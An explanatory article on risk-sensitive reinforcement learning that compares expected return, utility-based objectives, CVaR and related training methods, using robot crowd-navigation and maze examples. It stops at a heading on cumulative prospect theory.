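# How expected reward, CVaR and cumulative prospect theory shape the outcomes of reinforcement-learning agents

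## Returns, outcome distributions and objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, usually on average. An agent's results can vary from run to run, and researchers have borrowed other ways to score them from finance and psychology. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) scores an agent on its worst runs. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) models how people judge gambles and can be used to score an agent's runs in the same way.

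*Deep CPT-RL* (Markowitz, Chau and Wang, 2021) tested human-like attitudes to risk on a task where an agent must cross a crowd. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent version, in which a simulated robot drives across a square 12 metres on a side, among 20 moving discs representing pedestrians. Ten times a second, the robot observes where everything is and picks a speed and a turning rate. Each attempt is called an episode and ends when the robot reaches its goal, hits something or runs out of time. The reward is +20 for reaching the goal, −20 for a collision, and otherwise two points for every metre of progress, with small penalties for turning and reversing.

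The return is the total reward of one episode:

$$Z = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. When $\gamma = 1$, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. When $\gamma$ is below 1, later rewards count for less, so a goal bonus adds more to the return the earlier the agent reaches the goal, even when no reward depends on time.

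An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as assigning either one action to each situation or a probability to each possible action.

### Why returns vary

A policy run many times will produce many different returns. Much of the variation comes from the environment. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, the discs start from random positions, and each one mostly keeps to its course but sometimes swerves left or right. Twenty discs can swerve in many combinations, some of which end in collisions that would not happen if every disc moved predictably. The agent's own actions add to the variation when its policy is random. Policies are normally random during training because the agent has to try new actions to find out which ones work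 better.

Differences between training and use add another kind of variation. When Wang and colleagues put their best robot, trained among 20 discs, into a crowd of 30, its collision rate rose from 2.6% to 7.8%. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) separates inherent uncertainty, the randomness of the system itself, from parametric uncertainty, which is imperfect knowledge of the system's parameters. CVaR, CPT and related objectives use the distribution of returns that a policy produces in training, which doesn't include returns from a denser crowd that never occurred in training. An agent trained to avoid bad episodes may still cope better with the denser crowd, but these objectives, as defined, don't guarantee it.

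### Describing the spread

The outcome distribution of a policy lists every return it can produce, with its probability. Two functions describe it. The cumulative distribution function gives the probability that an episode returns $x$ or less:

$$F(x) = P(Z \le x)$$

The quantile function $F^{-1}(u)$ inverts $F$, mapping a probability $u$ to a return. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the smallest return $x$ for which $F(x)$ is at least $u$. If 100 episodes are ordered from worst to best, $F^{-1}(0.05)$ is roughly the return of the fifth. The average return is the area under the quantile function between $u = 0$ and $u = 1$, so every rank has equal weight.

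That single number can leave out a lot. Wang and colleagues tested their robot with and without a safety layer, a small optimisation step that corrects the steering commands before the robot carries them out.

| Robot | Average return | Collisions | Time-outs | Time per successful crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety layer | 3.31 | 19.6% | 0% | 6.4 s |
| With safety layer | 3.21 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 14.4 s |

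The robot that crashes in one crossing out of five has a slightly higher average return than the careful robot. This is presumably mainly because the careful robot reaches its goal bonus eight seconds later, and discounting over that delay lowers its return by about as much as avoiding crashes raises it. From the average returns alone, the two robots would look nearly identical.

The designer has to decide whether the trade is a good one. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), a study of simulated pedestrians, gives the example of whether arriving two seconds sooner is worth a 5% higher risk of bumping into someone.

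### Two routes through a crowd

In an invented example, the robot can either drive straight through the crowd or go around it. Returns range from 0 to 1, and a crash on either route gives a return of 0.1.

| Route | Return without a crash | Return with a crash | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.8 (probability 0.9) | 0.1 (probability 0.1) | 0.73 |
| Detour | 0.65 (probability 0.99) | 0.1 (probability 0.01) | 0.6445 |

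The average return is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 on the direct route and 0.99 × 0.65 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.6445 on the other. A risk-neutral agent, which maximises the average return, therefore takes the direct route and crashes in one episode out of ten. It would choose that route at any crash probability below about 22%.

The quantile functions of the two routes differ everywhere except in the worst 1% of episodes, where both routes return 0.1. Over the next 9% of ranks, the direct route still returns 0.1 while the detour returns 0.65. Over the remaining 90%, the direct route returns 0.8 and the detour still returns 0.65. The direct route's average return is therefore higher by 0.9 × 0.15 − 0.09 × 0.55 = 0.0855. Neither route is better at every rank, so an objective that gave more weight to the low ranks, or less to the increase from 0.65 to 0.8, could favor the detour.

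### Revaluing returns and reweighting probabilities

The two basic ways an objective can depart from the average are to change the value it assigns to each return and to change the weight it gives each probability.

A utility function $U$ changes how much each return is worth, and the agent maximises the average of $U(Z)$ instead of the average of $Z$. The agent is risk-neutral if $U$ is linear, risk-averse if $U$ is concave (flattening as returns increase), and risk-seeking if $U$ is convex. If the crash has utility 0 and the fast crossing has utility 1, the direct route has an average utility of 0.9, and the detour is better when its slow crossing has a utility above 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. A linear utility would give the slow crossing only 0.79, so $U$ must be fairly strongly concave for the robot to take the detour.

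Reweighting leaves the returns alone and moves probability towards some ranks and away from others. Bastani and colleagues write the whole family of such objectives as

$$\Phi = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\, dG(u)$$

where $G$ rises from 0 to 1 and fixes how much weight each stretch of ranks receives. With $G(u) = u$ the formula gives the ordinary average. Suppose instead that the worst third of episodes gets triple weight and the rest none. The crash on the direct route now counts for 0.3 and the crash on the detour for 0.03. The scores become 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59 for the direct route and 0.97 × 0.65 + 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.6335 for the detour, and the robot goes around. Doubling the weight of the worst half would not have been enough; the switch comes at a factor of about 2.3.

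*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney et al., 2018) traces both expected utility and the reweighted average of returns to theories of rational choice. Maximising expected utility follows from four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Under one of these, independence, if X is better than Y, then a gamble between X and a third option Z is better than the same gamble between Y and Z. In 1987 Menahem Yaari replaced independence with an axiom about blending the returns themselves, rank by rank, and showed that the rule then becomes to maximise the reweighted average.

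The two approaches can lead to different choices, although Dabney and colleagues call them fundamentally equivalent, and as general recipes for risk sensitivity they may be. In the two-route example, suppose a coin is tossed before the robot sets out on its chosen route. On heads, the crowd clears and the robot gets a return of 1 whichever route it chose; on tails, it takes that route as before. The toss doesn't affect the choice under expected utility, but it does under the triple weighting. The worst third of all episodes now lies entirely on the tails side and makes up two thirds of it, so the crashes are diluted. The direct route scores 0.695 and the detour 0.642, so the robot that previously took the detour now drives straight through, even though the crowd it meets after tails is exactly as dangerous as before.

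The common objectives fit into this scheme as follows.

The expected-reward objective weights returns by their probabilities without transforming either. It remains the default. For example, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the objective of reinforcement learning as maximising expected return, without qualification.

Exponential utility revalues returns and leaves probabilities as they are. Its usual form is

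$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log E\left[e^{\beta Z}\right]$$

where a negative $\beta$ makes the agent risk-averse and a positive one risk-seeking. At $\beta = -3$ the direct route scores 0.620 and the detour 0.636. For small $\beta$, as Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the expression is close to the average plus $\beta/2$ times the variance.

Mean-variance objectives explicitly trade the average return against its spread, for example by capping the variance or subtracting a multiple $c$ of the standard deviation. Exponential utility makes approximately the same trade. Mean-variance objectives roughly belong with the utility-based ones, since they score each return by its squared distance from the average, although that average changes with the policy. The standard deviations here are 0.21 for the direct route and 0.055 for the detour, so subtracting $c$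 standard deviations favors the detour once $c$ exceeds about 0.55. A drawback of variance is that an unusually good episode raises it just as an unusually bad one does.

CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. It changes how much weight each episode gets but not the value assigned to its return. The triple weighting above is CVaR at α = 1/3.

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) values returns as gains or losses from a reference point and also distorts their probabilities, using separate functions for gains and losses. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, show that expected return, expected utility and CVaR are special cases of CPT, with suitable choices of these functions.

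### How training raises an objective

A score is of little use to a neural network without a way to improve it. Policy gradient methods do this by making the actions from better-scoring episodes more likely. For the average return $J(\theta) = E[Z]$ the basic formula is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = E\left[\, Z \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The gradient $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to shift the parameters so that this action becomes more likely. Each episode contributes the sum of these directions for the actions it contained, multiplied by its return.

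The average return is each episode's probability times its return, summed over all possible episodes, and the gradient of a probability $P$ equals $P \nabla \log P$. An episode's probability is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, so its logarithm is a sum. Only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$, so the environment's terms vanish from the gradient, and the agent can learn to cross a crowd without a model of how crowds move.

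In practice, the algorithm estimates the expectation from samples. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, collects a batch of complete episodes, computes their returns, shifts the parameters along the estimated gradient, then discards the batch and repeats the process with the new policy. Many versions, including the one in the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), multiply each action's term in the gradient only by the reward that came after it, since an action cannot affect rewards the agent had already collected.

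Suppose the robot picks the direct route with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is the only parameter and $p$ starts at 0.5. On the direct route, a fast crossing raises $\theta$ by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and a crash raises it by 0.05. On the detour, a slow crossing lowers $\theta$ by 0.325 and a crash lowers it by 0.05. Averaged over all four cases, the change in $\theta$ is +0.021, so the direct route becomes more likely, and its probability keeps rising until the robot hardly ever takes the detour.

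The crash on the direct route also pushed $\theta$ up because its return was positive. Only a negative return lowers an action's probability, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. Subtracting a constant such as 0.5 from every return would make the crash push $\theta$ down without changing the average push. The crashes and fast crossings together determine how the policy changes, and for the direct route they add up to 0.73. The method doesn't guarantee the best policy overall, because the gradient is only a local direction. A large network can settle on a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different one would score higher.

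Other objectives replace $Z$ with a different multiplier. With a utility function, the multiplier is simply $U(Z)$. Reweighting is harder because an episode's weight depends on its rank among all the episodes the policy could have produced, so it can't be calculated from that episode alone. The algorithm also has to estimate the outcome distribution, which shifts with every policy update.

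## Conditional value at risk: training on the worst episodes

CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes, has a simple form in terms of the quantile function:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\, du$$

At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average return, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst return the policy can produce. In finance it is also called expected shortfall. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a patient who needs a knee replacement. Most people have the operation only once or twice, so the range of results from a single operation may matter more to them than the average over hundreds.

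In the two-route example at α = 0.25, the worst quarter of direct crossings contains the 10% that crash and another 15% that are fast and safe, so the direct route's CVaR is (0.10 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.8)/0.25 = 0.52. The detour's CVaR is (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.24 × 0.65)/0.25 = 0.628, so the robot takes the detour. At α = 0.5, both averages include more safe crossings, and the direct route has the higher CVaR, 0.66 compared with 0.639.

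| α | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.628 |
| 0.43 | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.639 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.6445 |

When α is at least 0.1, the worst fraction of episodes contains every crash on either route. The direct route then scores 0.8 − 0.07/α, where 0.07 is the crash probability times the 0.7 reduction in reward from a crash, and the detour scores 0.65 − 0.0055/α. The scores are equal when 0.15 = 0.0645/α, which gives α = 0.43. Making α smaller doesn't always make the agent more careful, because at or below 0.01 both routes get the same score, even though the direct route crashes ten times as often.

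Many papers define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile. Keramati and colleagues note that this average agrees with the integral when returns vary continuously. But it can be wrong when many episodes share the same return. On the direct route, the 25% quantile is 0.8 and no return is higher, so the average would include every return and give 0.73 instead of 0.52.

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is also the answer to a small maximisation problem:

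$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_k \left\{ k - \frac{1}{\alpha} E\left[(k - Z)^+\right] \right\}$$

Here $k$ is a target return and $(k - Z)^+$ is the shortfall, the amount by which an episode misses the target, or zero if it doesn't. Raising $k$ slightly increases the first term by the same amount but also increases the shortfall of every episode below the target. The whole expression increases as long as fewer than a fraction α of episodes fall short, so the best $k$ is the α-quantile. On the direct route at α = 0.25, a target of 0.8 gives 0.8 − 4 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, while a target of 0.5 would give 0.34 and a target of 1 would give −0.08.

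For any fixed target $k$, the expression in braces is an expected utility, where utility increases linearly with the return up to $k$ and stays constant above it. CVaR itself isn't an expected utility, because the best $k$ changes with the policy, but several of the training methods below rely on this form.

### Returns above the quantile

CVaR does not change when episodes above the quantile improve. Suppose the best three quarters of episodes on the direct route returned 5 instead of 0.8. The average return would rise from 0.73 to 3.88, but CVaR at α = 0.25 would still be 0.52, so the detour would still score higher.

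This also means that policies with the same CVaR can have very different average returns. Once an episode has gone so well that it can no longer end up in the worst fraction, CVaR puts little restriction on what the agent does next. An earlier planning method still guarded against the worst possible outcome in these situations. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) presents a method that maximises the average return instead, while keeping the best achievable CVaR.

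Another way to give the better episodes some weight is to include the average return in the objective. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) does this with a mean-CVaR objective. If the robot maximised a weighted sum of its average return and its CVaR at α = 0.25, it would take the detour once CVaR had more than about 44% of the weight. A designer could also set a minimum CVaR and maximise the average among the policies that meet it.

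### Coherence and worsened conditions

CVaR is a coherent risk measure, a class that Philippe Artzner and colleagues defined in 1999 by four conditions, restated here for returns. A policy that returns at least as much as another in every case must not score lower. Adding a constant to every return must add the same constant to the score, and doubling every return must double the score. The score of the sum of two returns must be at least the sum of their scores, so an agent is never penalized for spreading its risk.

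Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping* that mean-variance objectives and plain quantiles are not coherent. For example, a policy that returns 10 in one episode out of 100 and 0 otherwise is never worse than a policy that always returns 0. Yet its average minus one standard deviation is about −0.9, so a mean-variance agent could turn down a free chance of a gain. For quantiles, take two independent bets that each lose 1 with probability 4%. The 5% quantile is 0 for either bet alone but −1 for both together, because the chance of at least one loss is 7.8%. A quantile also doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. The 25% quantile is 0.8 on the direct route and 0.65 on the detour, and neither would change if a crash destroyed the robot.

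Coherence has a practical consequence, which is that CVaR equals an ordinary average under worse odds. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, start from this form, written here for returns:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi} E[\xi Z], \qquad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad E[\xi] = 1$$

The factor $\xi$ multiplies the probability of each outcome. At α = 0.25 it can be at most 4, so the worst case for the direct route raises the crash probability from 10% to 40%. The average return is then 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, the same as the CVaR. On the detour, the crash probability rises from 1% to 4% and the average return is 0.628. Choosing between these routes by CVaR at α = 0.25 is therefore the same as choosing by average return if crashes were four times as common.

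Chow and colleagues extend this to tasks with many steps. They imagine an adversary who can multiply the probabilities of the environment's responses at every step, as long as the product of these factors along any episode doesn't exceed 1/α, which is 20 at α = 0.05. The adversary could double the probability of four unlucky swerves in a row, for a product of 16, but doubling a fifth would raise it to 32. Because the adversary can't make every step go as badly as possible, this kind of robustness is less conservative than planning against an opponent with no overall limit.

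The result gives some support to the idea that a CVaR-trained robot will also cope with a harder crowd. The guarantee can extend to 20 discs that swerve more often than in training, but not to the crowd of 30, because that crowd had zero probability in training and multiplying zero by any factor can't raise it.

### One batch of CVaR training

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the policy gradient for CVaR. Given a batch of $N$ episodes with returns $Z_1, \dots, Z_N$, the estimate is

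$$\frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i:\, Z_i \le \hat{q}} (Z_i - \hat{q}) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the batch's estimate of the α-quantile. The algorithm sorts the episodes by return, takes the return at position αN (rounded up) as $\hat{q}$, and discards every episode above it. In the episodes that remain, it multiplies the usual gradient directions by $Z_i - \hat{q}$.

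Suppose the robot chooses either route with probability 0.5 and collects a batch of 20 episodes, with α = 0.25. A typical batch might contain one crash and nine fast crossings on the direct route, and ten slow crossings on the detour. The five worst episodes are the crash and four slow crossings, so $\hat{q}$ is the fifth-worst return, 0.65. The algorithm discards all nine fast crossings. The slow crossings contribute nothing because their returns equal $\hat{q}$, so only the crash affects the update, with a multiplier of 0.1 − 0.65 = −0.55. For the single parameter θ of the earlier example, its contribution is −0.55 × 0.5 = −0.275, and dividing by αN = 5 gives −0.055. This update makes the robot less likely to take the direct route, whereas the expected-reward update from the same starting point made it more likely.

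The multiplier is never positive, so this method can only push the policy away from the actions it took in bad episodes. Other actions become more likely only because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

Expected-reward training works whichever constant is subtracted from the returns, but CVaR training requires subtracting the α-quantile. The worst fraction always has size α, so when a bad episode becomes less likely, an episode from just above the quantile replaces it in the average. The improvement is the difference between the two returns. Tamar and colleagues show that omitting this subtraction can make the error in the gradient arbitrarily large. Some bias remains even with the subtraction, because the quantile is estimated from a finite batch, but it shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Their proofs assume that returns vary continuously.

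The method provably converges to a local optimum, which can be a bad one even in the two-route example. Suppose the robot starts out taking the direct route with probability 0.9. Crashes and slow crossings then make up only 19% of episodes, so the 25% quantile is 0.8, the return of a fast crossing. Slow crossings all count as bad episodes, each with a multiplier of −0.15, and their combined effect outweighs that of the crashes. The robot therefore learns to always take the direct route, with a CVaR of 0.52, although always taking the detour would give 0.628.

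For a fixed target $k$, the expression in the maximisation formula is a straight line in the probability of taking the direct route. CVaR is the maximum of all these lines, so it curves upwards, with a peak at each end and its lowest point at a probability of about 0.83. Gradient ascent climbs to the peak on whichever side of that point it starts. A robot that has first learned to maximise its average return starts on the side that leads to the lower peak.

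### Blindness to success

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) describes two problems with discarding the better episodes. The first is that it wastes data. With α = 0.05 and a batch of 400 episodes, the agent learns from only 20. The second is what the paper calls blindness to success. Early in training, some episodes go well because the agent happened to try something good. If those episodes fall outside the worst fraction, the algorithm discards them and the agent doesn't learn what worked.

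This can stop training. Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a β-tail barrier if its returns at all ranks from 0 to β are identical. If β is larger than α, every episode in the worst fraction α has a return equal to the quantile, so its multiplier is zero. The algorithm discards the other episodes, so the gradient vanishes and the policy doesn't change. Tail barriers are common when rewards take only a few values. For example, all the episodes in which a robot runs out of time without making progress may have the same return.

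Random variation between batches could in principle free the policy. If a batch happened to contain unusually few episodes from the barrier, its estimated quantile would lie above the barrier and the gradient would no longer be zero. Greenberg and colleagues show that the probability of this happening at least once in $n$ updates is at most

$$n\, e^{-2N(\beta - \alpha)^2}$$

On average, a fraction β of the batch comes from the barrier, and escape requires that fraction to fall below α. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how likely a sample average is to stray far from the true average, bounds the chance of escape in one batch. As long as the gradient is zero, the policy doesn't change, so this chance stays the same for each new batch and is at most $n$ times as large over $n$ batches. With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per batch, the probability of escaping in a million updates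 is below $10^{-7}$. Larger batches make escape less likely because they estimate the quantile more accurately. With only 20 episodes per batch, the bound exceeds 1 after five updates and so gives no information about the chance of escape.

### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small navigation task, the Guarded Maze. The agent starts in the lower left of an 8-by-8 maze and gets 16 points for reaching a target. It loses one point per step, up to a maximum of 32. The short path to the target crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes. When the guard is there, the agent loses a random amount that averages 32 points, so the average loss from crossing is 6.4 points over all episodes. The short path has the best average return, but the long path, which avoids the zone, has the best CVaR at α = 0.05.

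At the start of training, the agent reached the target by the short path in about 70% of episodes and by the long path in about 10%. Trained with the standard CVaR gradient, it learned to avoid the short path, and by around the 15th batch it was taking the long path in up to half of all episodes. These long-path episodes were never among the worst 5%, so the optimiser never used them. Before long, the worst 5% consisted entirely of episodes where the agent wandered around without meeting the guard or finding the target, for a return of exactly −32. At one point this tail barrier covered 90% of episodes, and the final policy never reached the target.

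| Training method | Average return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk), Greenberg and colleagues' method, makes two changes to CVaR training. The first is a soft-risk schedule, which starts at α = 1, so that the optimiser uses every episode, and lowers α linearly to its target over the first 80% of training. The second is a sampler that tracks which conditions occurred with the worst returns and draws them more often, in this case by raising the probability of a guard and the average charge. A fifth of the episodes in each batch still come from the original conditions. The over-sampled episodes get lower weights to correct for how often they appear.

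Neither change was enough on its own in the maze. With only the schedule, the agent saw the long-path episodes but learned the short path while α was still high. By the time α was low enough to make the short path unattractive, the agent no longer tried the long one. With only the sampler, it remained blind to success. Starting from a policy trained on expected reward didn't help either, because the agent went back to the short path, much as in the two-route example.

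In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car for 30 seconds as closely as possible without hitting it. The leading car braked hard in about 4% of episodes. With α = 0.01, CeSoR had a 28% lower CVaR cost than the other methods. Its agent stayed farther behind the car, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare crashes of the agent trained on expected reward. The standard CVaR gradient did worse than expected-reward training even when scored on CVaR.

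A third task was to rent servers for a website whose traffic suddenly doubled about once every 72 one-hour episodes. The expected-reward agent normally ran four servers and added more when needed. The CeSoR agent did the same from a base of five, while the standard CVaR agent ran eight at all times. Compared with expected-reward training, the standard CVaR gradient lowered the CVaR cost by about a third but raised the average cost by about 60%. CeSoR lowered the CVaR cost by 44% and raised the average cost by 7%, which put its CVaR cost 17% below the standard method's and its average cost 33% below.

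When a CVaR-trained agent behaves badly, comparing its CVaR with that of other policies can help show whether the objective or the training is at fault. In the maze, wandering around scored −32 and the long path about −7, so the long path is clearly better by CVaR, and the training failed to find it. The same comparison would be useful for the CVaR-trained agent that did poorly in Markowitz and colleagues' crowd. If no known policy has a higher CVaR, the behaviour may be optimal under the objective, in which case better training won't change it.

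CeSoR requires the designer to control at least some of the training conditions and to choose in advance which ones to vary. This is easy in a simulator where a few parameters determine the difficulty, but harder on a real street.

### Learning from the other episodes

Later methods try to learn from the whole batch without controlling the environment. An early one, by Keramati and colleagues, changed how the agent explores. It made rarely tried actions look better than they did in the data by moving some probability from their worst returns to the highest possible return. The adjustment shrank as the agent gained experience with an action. In simulated machine-maintenance, diabetes and HIV-treatment tasks, the method found good CVaR policies substantially faster than simpler exploration did.

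**Policy mixing.** A driver on an empty motorway has no special reason to be cautious. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, argue that many tasks are like this and call for caution in only a few situations. Their agent combines two policies:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = w(s)\, \pi'(a \mid s) + (1 - w(s))\, \pi^n(a \mid s)$$

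The policy $\pi^n$ maximises expected reward and learns from all the episodes collected so far. The CVaR gradient trains only the adjustable policy $\pi'$ and the weight $w(s)$, which determines how often the agent uses $\pi'$ in situation $s$. In a version of the Guarded Maze, the agent needed $\pi'$ mainly around the start, where it had to turn away from the short path. After that it could head for the target. Because $\pi^n$ reaches the target fairly often from early in training, the worst episodes no longer all have the same return, so the gradient doesn't vanish.

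Luo and colleagues also tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which could run in either direction but received very noisy rewards on one side. With the standard CVaR gradient, the robots stayed close to where they started, while with the mixed policy they learned to run away from the noisy side. The method depends on the cautious policy and the expected-reward policy choosing the same actions most of the time. Mead and colleagues tried it on a lander that received, on average, a bonus for landing on the side of the ground with noisy rewards. The two policies then favored opposite sides, and the mixture followed the expected-reward policy.

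**Predictive CVaR.** Suppose two crossings are identical for the first three seconds, and then a pedestrian swerves in one of them and causes a crash. Standard CVaR training uses every action from the crossing that crashed and may use none from the other, even though the robot's first three seconds were the same in both. *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient* (Kim and Min, 2024) instead weights each reward by the probability, as predicted at that moment, that the episode will be in the worst fraction. The shared seconds then get the same weights in both crossings. If the predictions are accurate, and no single return has a positive probability of falling exactly at the quantile, the weighted rewards in an episode add up, on average, to α times the CVaR. The agent can then use ordinary policy gradients on all its episodes. The prediction needs only the current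 situation and the total reward so far, but the agent has to learn it while its policy is changing. *Predictive CVaR Q-learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) applies the idea to methods that learn the value of actions.

**Return capping.** Mead and colleagues keep every episode but cut off its return at a cap $C$, so the agent maximises

$$E[\min(Z, C)]$$

They prove that this gives a CVaR-optimal policy if $C$ is the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy's return. The result follows quickly from the maximisation formula. Since $\min(Z, C) = C - (C - Z)^+$, maximising the expected capped return is the same as maximising $C - \frac{1}{\alpha}E[(C - Z)^+]$. For any policy, this expression is at most the policy's CVaR, because CVaR is the maximum of the expression over all targets. The two are equal for the best CVaR policy, because $C$ is the α-quantile of its return. No policy can therefore score higher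 than the best CVaR policy, and any policy that ties with it must have the same CVaR.

In the two-route example at α = 0.25, the right cap is 0.65, the return of a slow crossing. The capped averages are 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.595 for the direct route and 0.6445 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. With this cap, safe crossings count equally on both routes, and only the crashes make a difference. The cap doesn't have to be exact, because the detour has the higher capped average for any cap between 0.1 and about 0.705. Above that, the extra value of fast crossings gives the direct route the higher average.

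The right cap isn't known in advance, so Mead and colleagues move it gradually towards the α-quantile of the current policy's returns. If that policy had a tail barrier, the cap would fall to the barrier and every capped return would be the same, so they also set a minimum cap. Where possible, they place it slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing, so that a successful episode always counts for more than a completely unproductive one.

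They tested this with six training runs per method on a harder version of the Guarded Maze, in which the agent kept losing points after 32 steps. All six runs with return capping found the long path, while none with the standard CVaR gradient reached the target. A stronger baseline applied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, to only the worst episodes. Two of its runs found the long path, one settled on the short path, and three never reached the target.

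In another test, a betting game, the player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time maximises the average return but loses everything in about 74% of games. Moderate betting gives the best CVaR at α = 0.2. An agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient learned not to bet at all, which gave a CVaR close to zero, while return capping found a better strategy. Here too, the extreme caution came from the training rather than from CVaR itself.

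The minimum cap mattered a great deal in some tasks. The theoretically correct cap gave the best results in the betting game, but in two versions of the maze it did worse than a lower cap. Early in training, it encouraged the agent to take the short path, which is easier to learn, and the agent then stopped exploring. On the lander, the low cap based on doing nothing didn't work reliably, so Mead and colleagues had to base the cap on a policy already trained for expected reward.

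### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, start from the fact that CVaR is the average of all quantiles between 0 and α. They maximise

$$(1 - \omega)\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) + \omega\, E_{\beta \sim U[0,\alpha]}\left[F^{-1}(\beta)\right]$$

where β is a random level between 0 and α. The two terms are the same number, so the weight $\omega$ doesn't change the objective. It changes how the agent estimates the gradient. The CVaR term uses the worst episodes, as before. For the quantile term, a neural network learns the quantiles of the return still to come from each situation. It can learn these from single steps of any episode, including the good ones.

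The researchers compared five methods on three tasks, with ten training runs each. The first task was a variant of the Guarded Maze with a random reward or penalty on the short path. In the second, a lander received a noisy reward if it landed on the right half of the ground. In the third, a pendulum had to stay upright without drifting into a region with noisy rewards.

| Method | Maze, α = 0.1 | Lander, α = 0.2 | Pendulum, α = 0.2 |
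|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | No useful policy | Slow improvement | Slow improvement, but avoided the noise |
| Predictive CVaR | Early progress, then failure | No useful policy | High returns, but didn't reliably avoid the noise |
| Policy mixing | Not tested | Slightly better than the standard gradient | Faster than the standard gradient, slower than the others |
| Return capping | High returns, but took the long path only in some runs | High returns, but didn't always land on the left | High returns, but didn't reliably avoid the noise |
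| Quantile gradient | Quickly settled on the long path | Landed on the left almost every time | High returns, and avoided the noise |

The quantile method also had the highest CVaR on the lander. The conditions were particularly hard for the standard gradient because Luo and Delage updated the policy after every 20 episodes, so at α = 0.1 the worst fraction contained only two. The better episode's return was the estimated quantile, which gave it a multiplier of zero, so the agent learned from at most one episode in 20.

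The comparison with return capping is less conclusive. Mead and colleagues built return capping on PPO, which reuses each batch for several small updates. Luo and Delage used a simpler type of policy gradient for all the methods to make the comparison more even, and they note that their results may therefore differ from the original ones. This change may partly explain return capping's poor runs in the maze.

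The maze is a stronger test than the lander, because in the maze the agent has to accept a lower average return to get a better CVaR. The noise on the lander averages zero, so landing on the left doesn't lower the average return. Mead and colleagues had criticised this design for that reason, and added a 70-point bonus on the noisy side in their own version. Luo and Delage's lander results show that their method can learn to avoid a pointless risk, but not how it would handle one that raises the average return, which is the usual situation for a robot that could save time by driving through a crowd.

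All five methods trained policies that choose actions from the current state alone, although the best policy for CVaR may also depend on the rewards collected so far. Luo and Delage leave open whether their quantile updates converge to the best state-only policy from an arbitrary starting point. They suggest reducing $\omega$ to zero over time, so that the method becomes the standard CVaR gradient and has the same guarantee of reaching a local optimum.

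## Cumulative prospect theory: reference points, loss aversion and weighted probabilities

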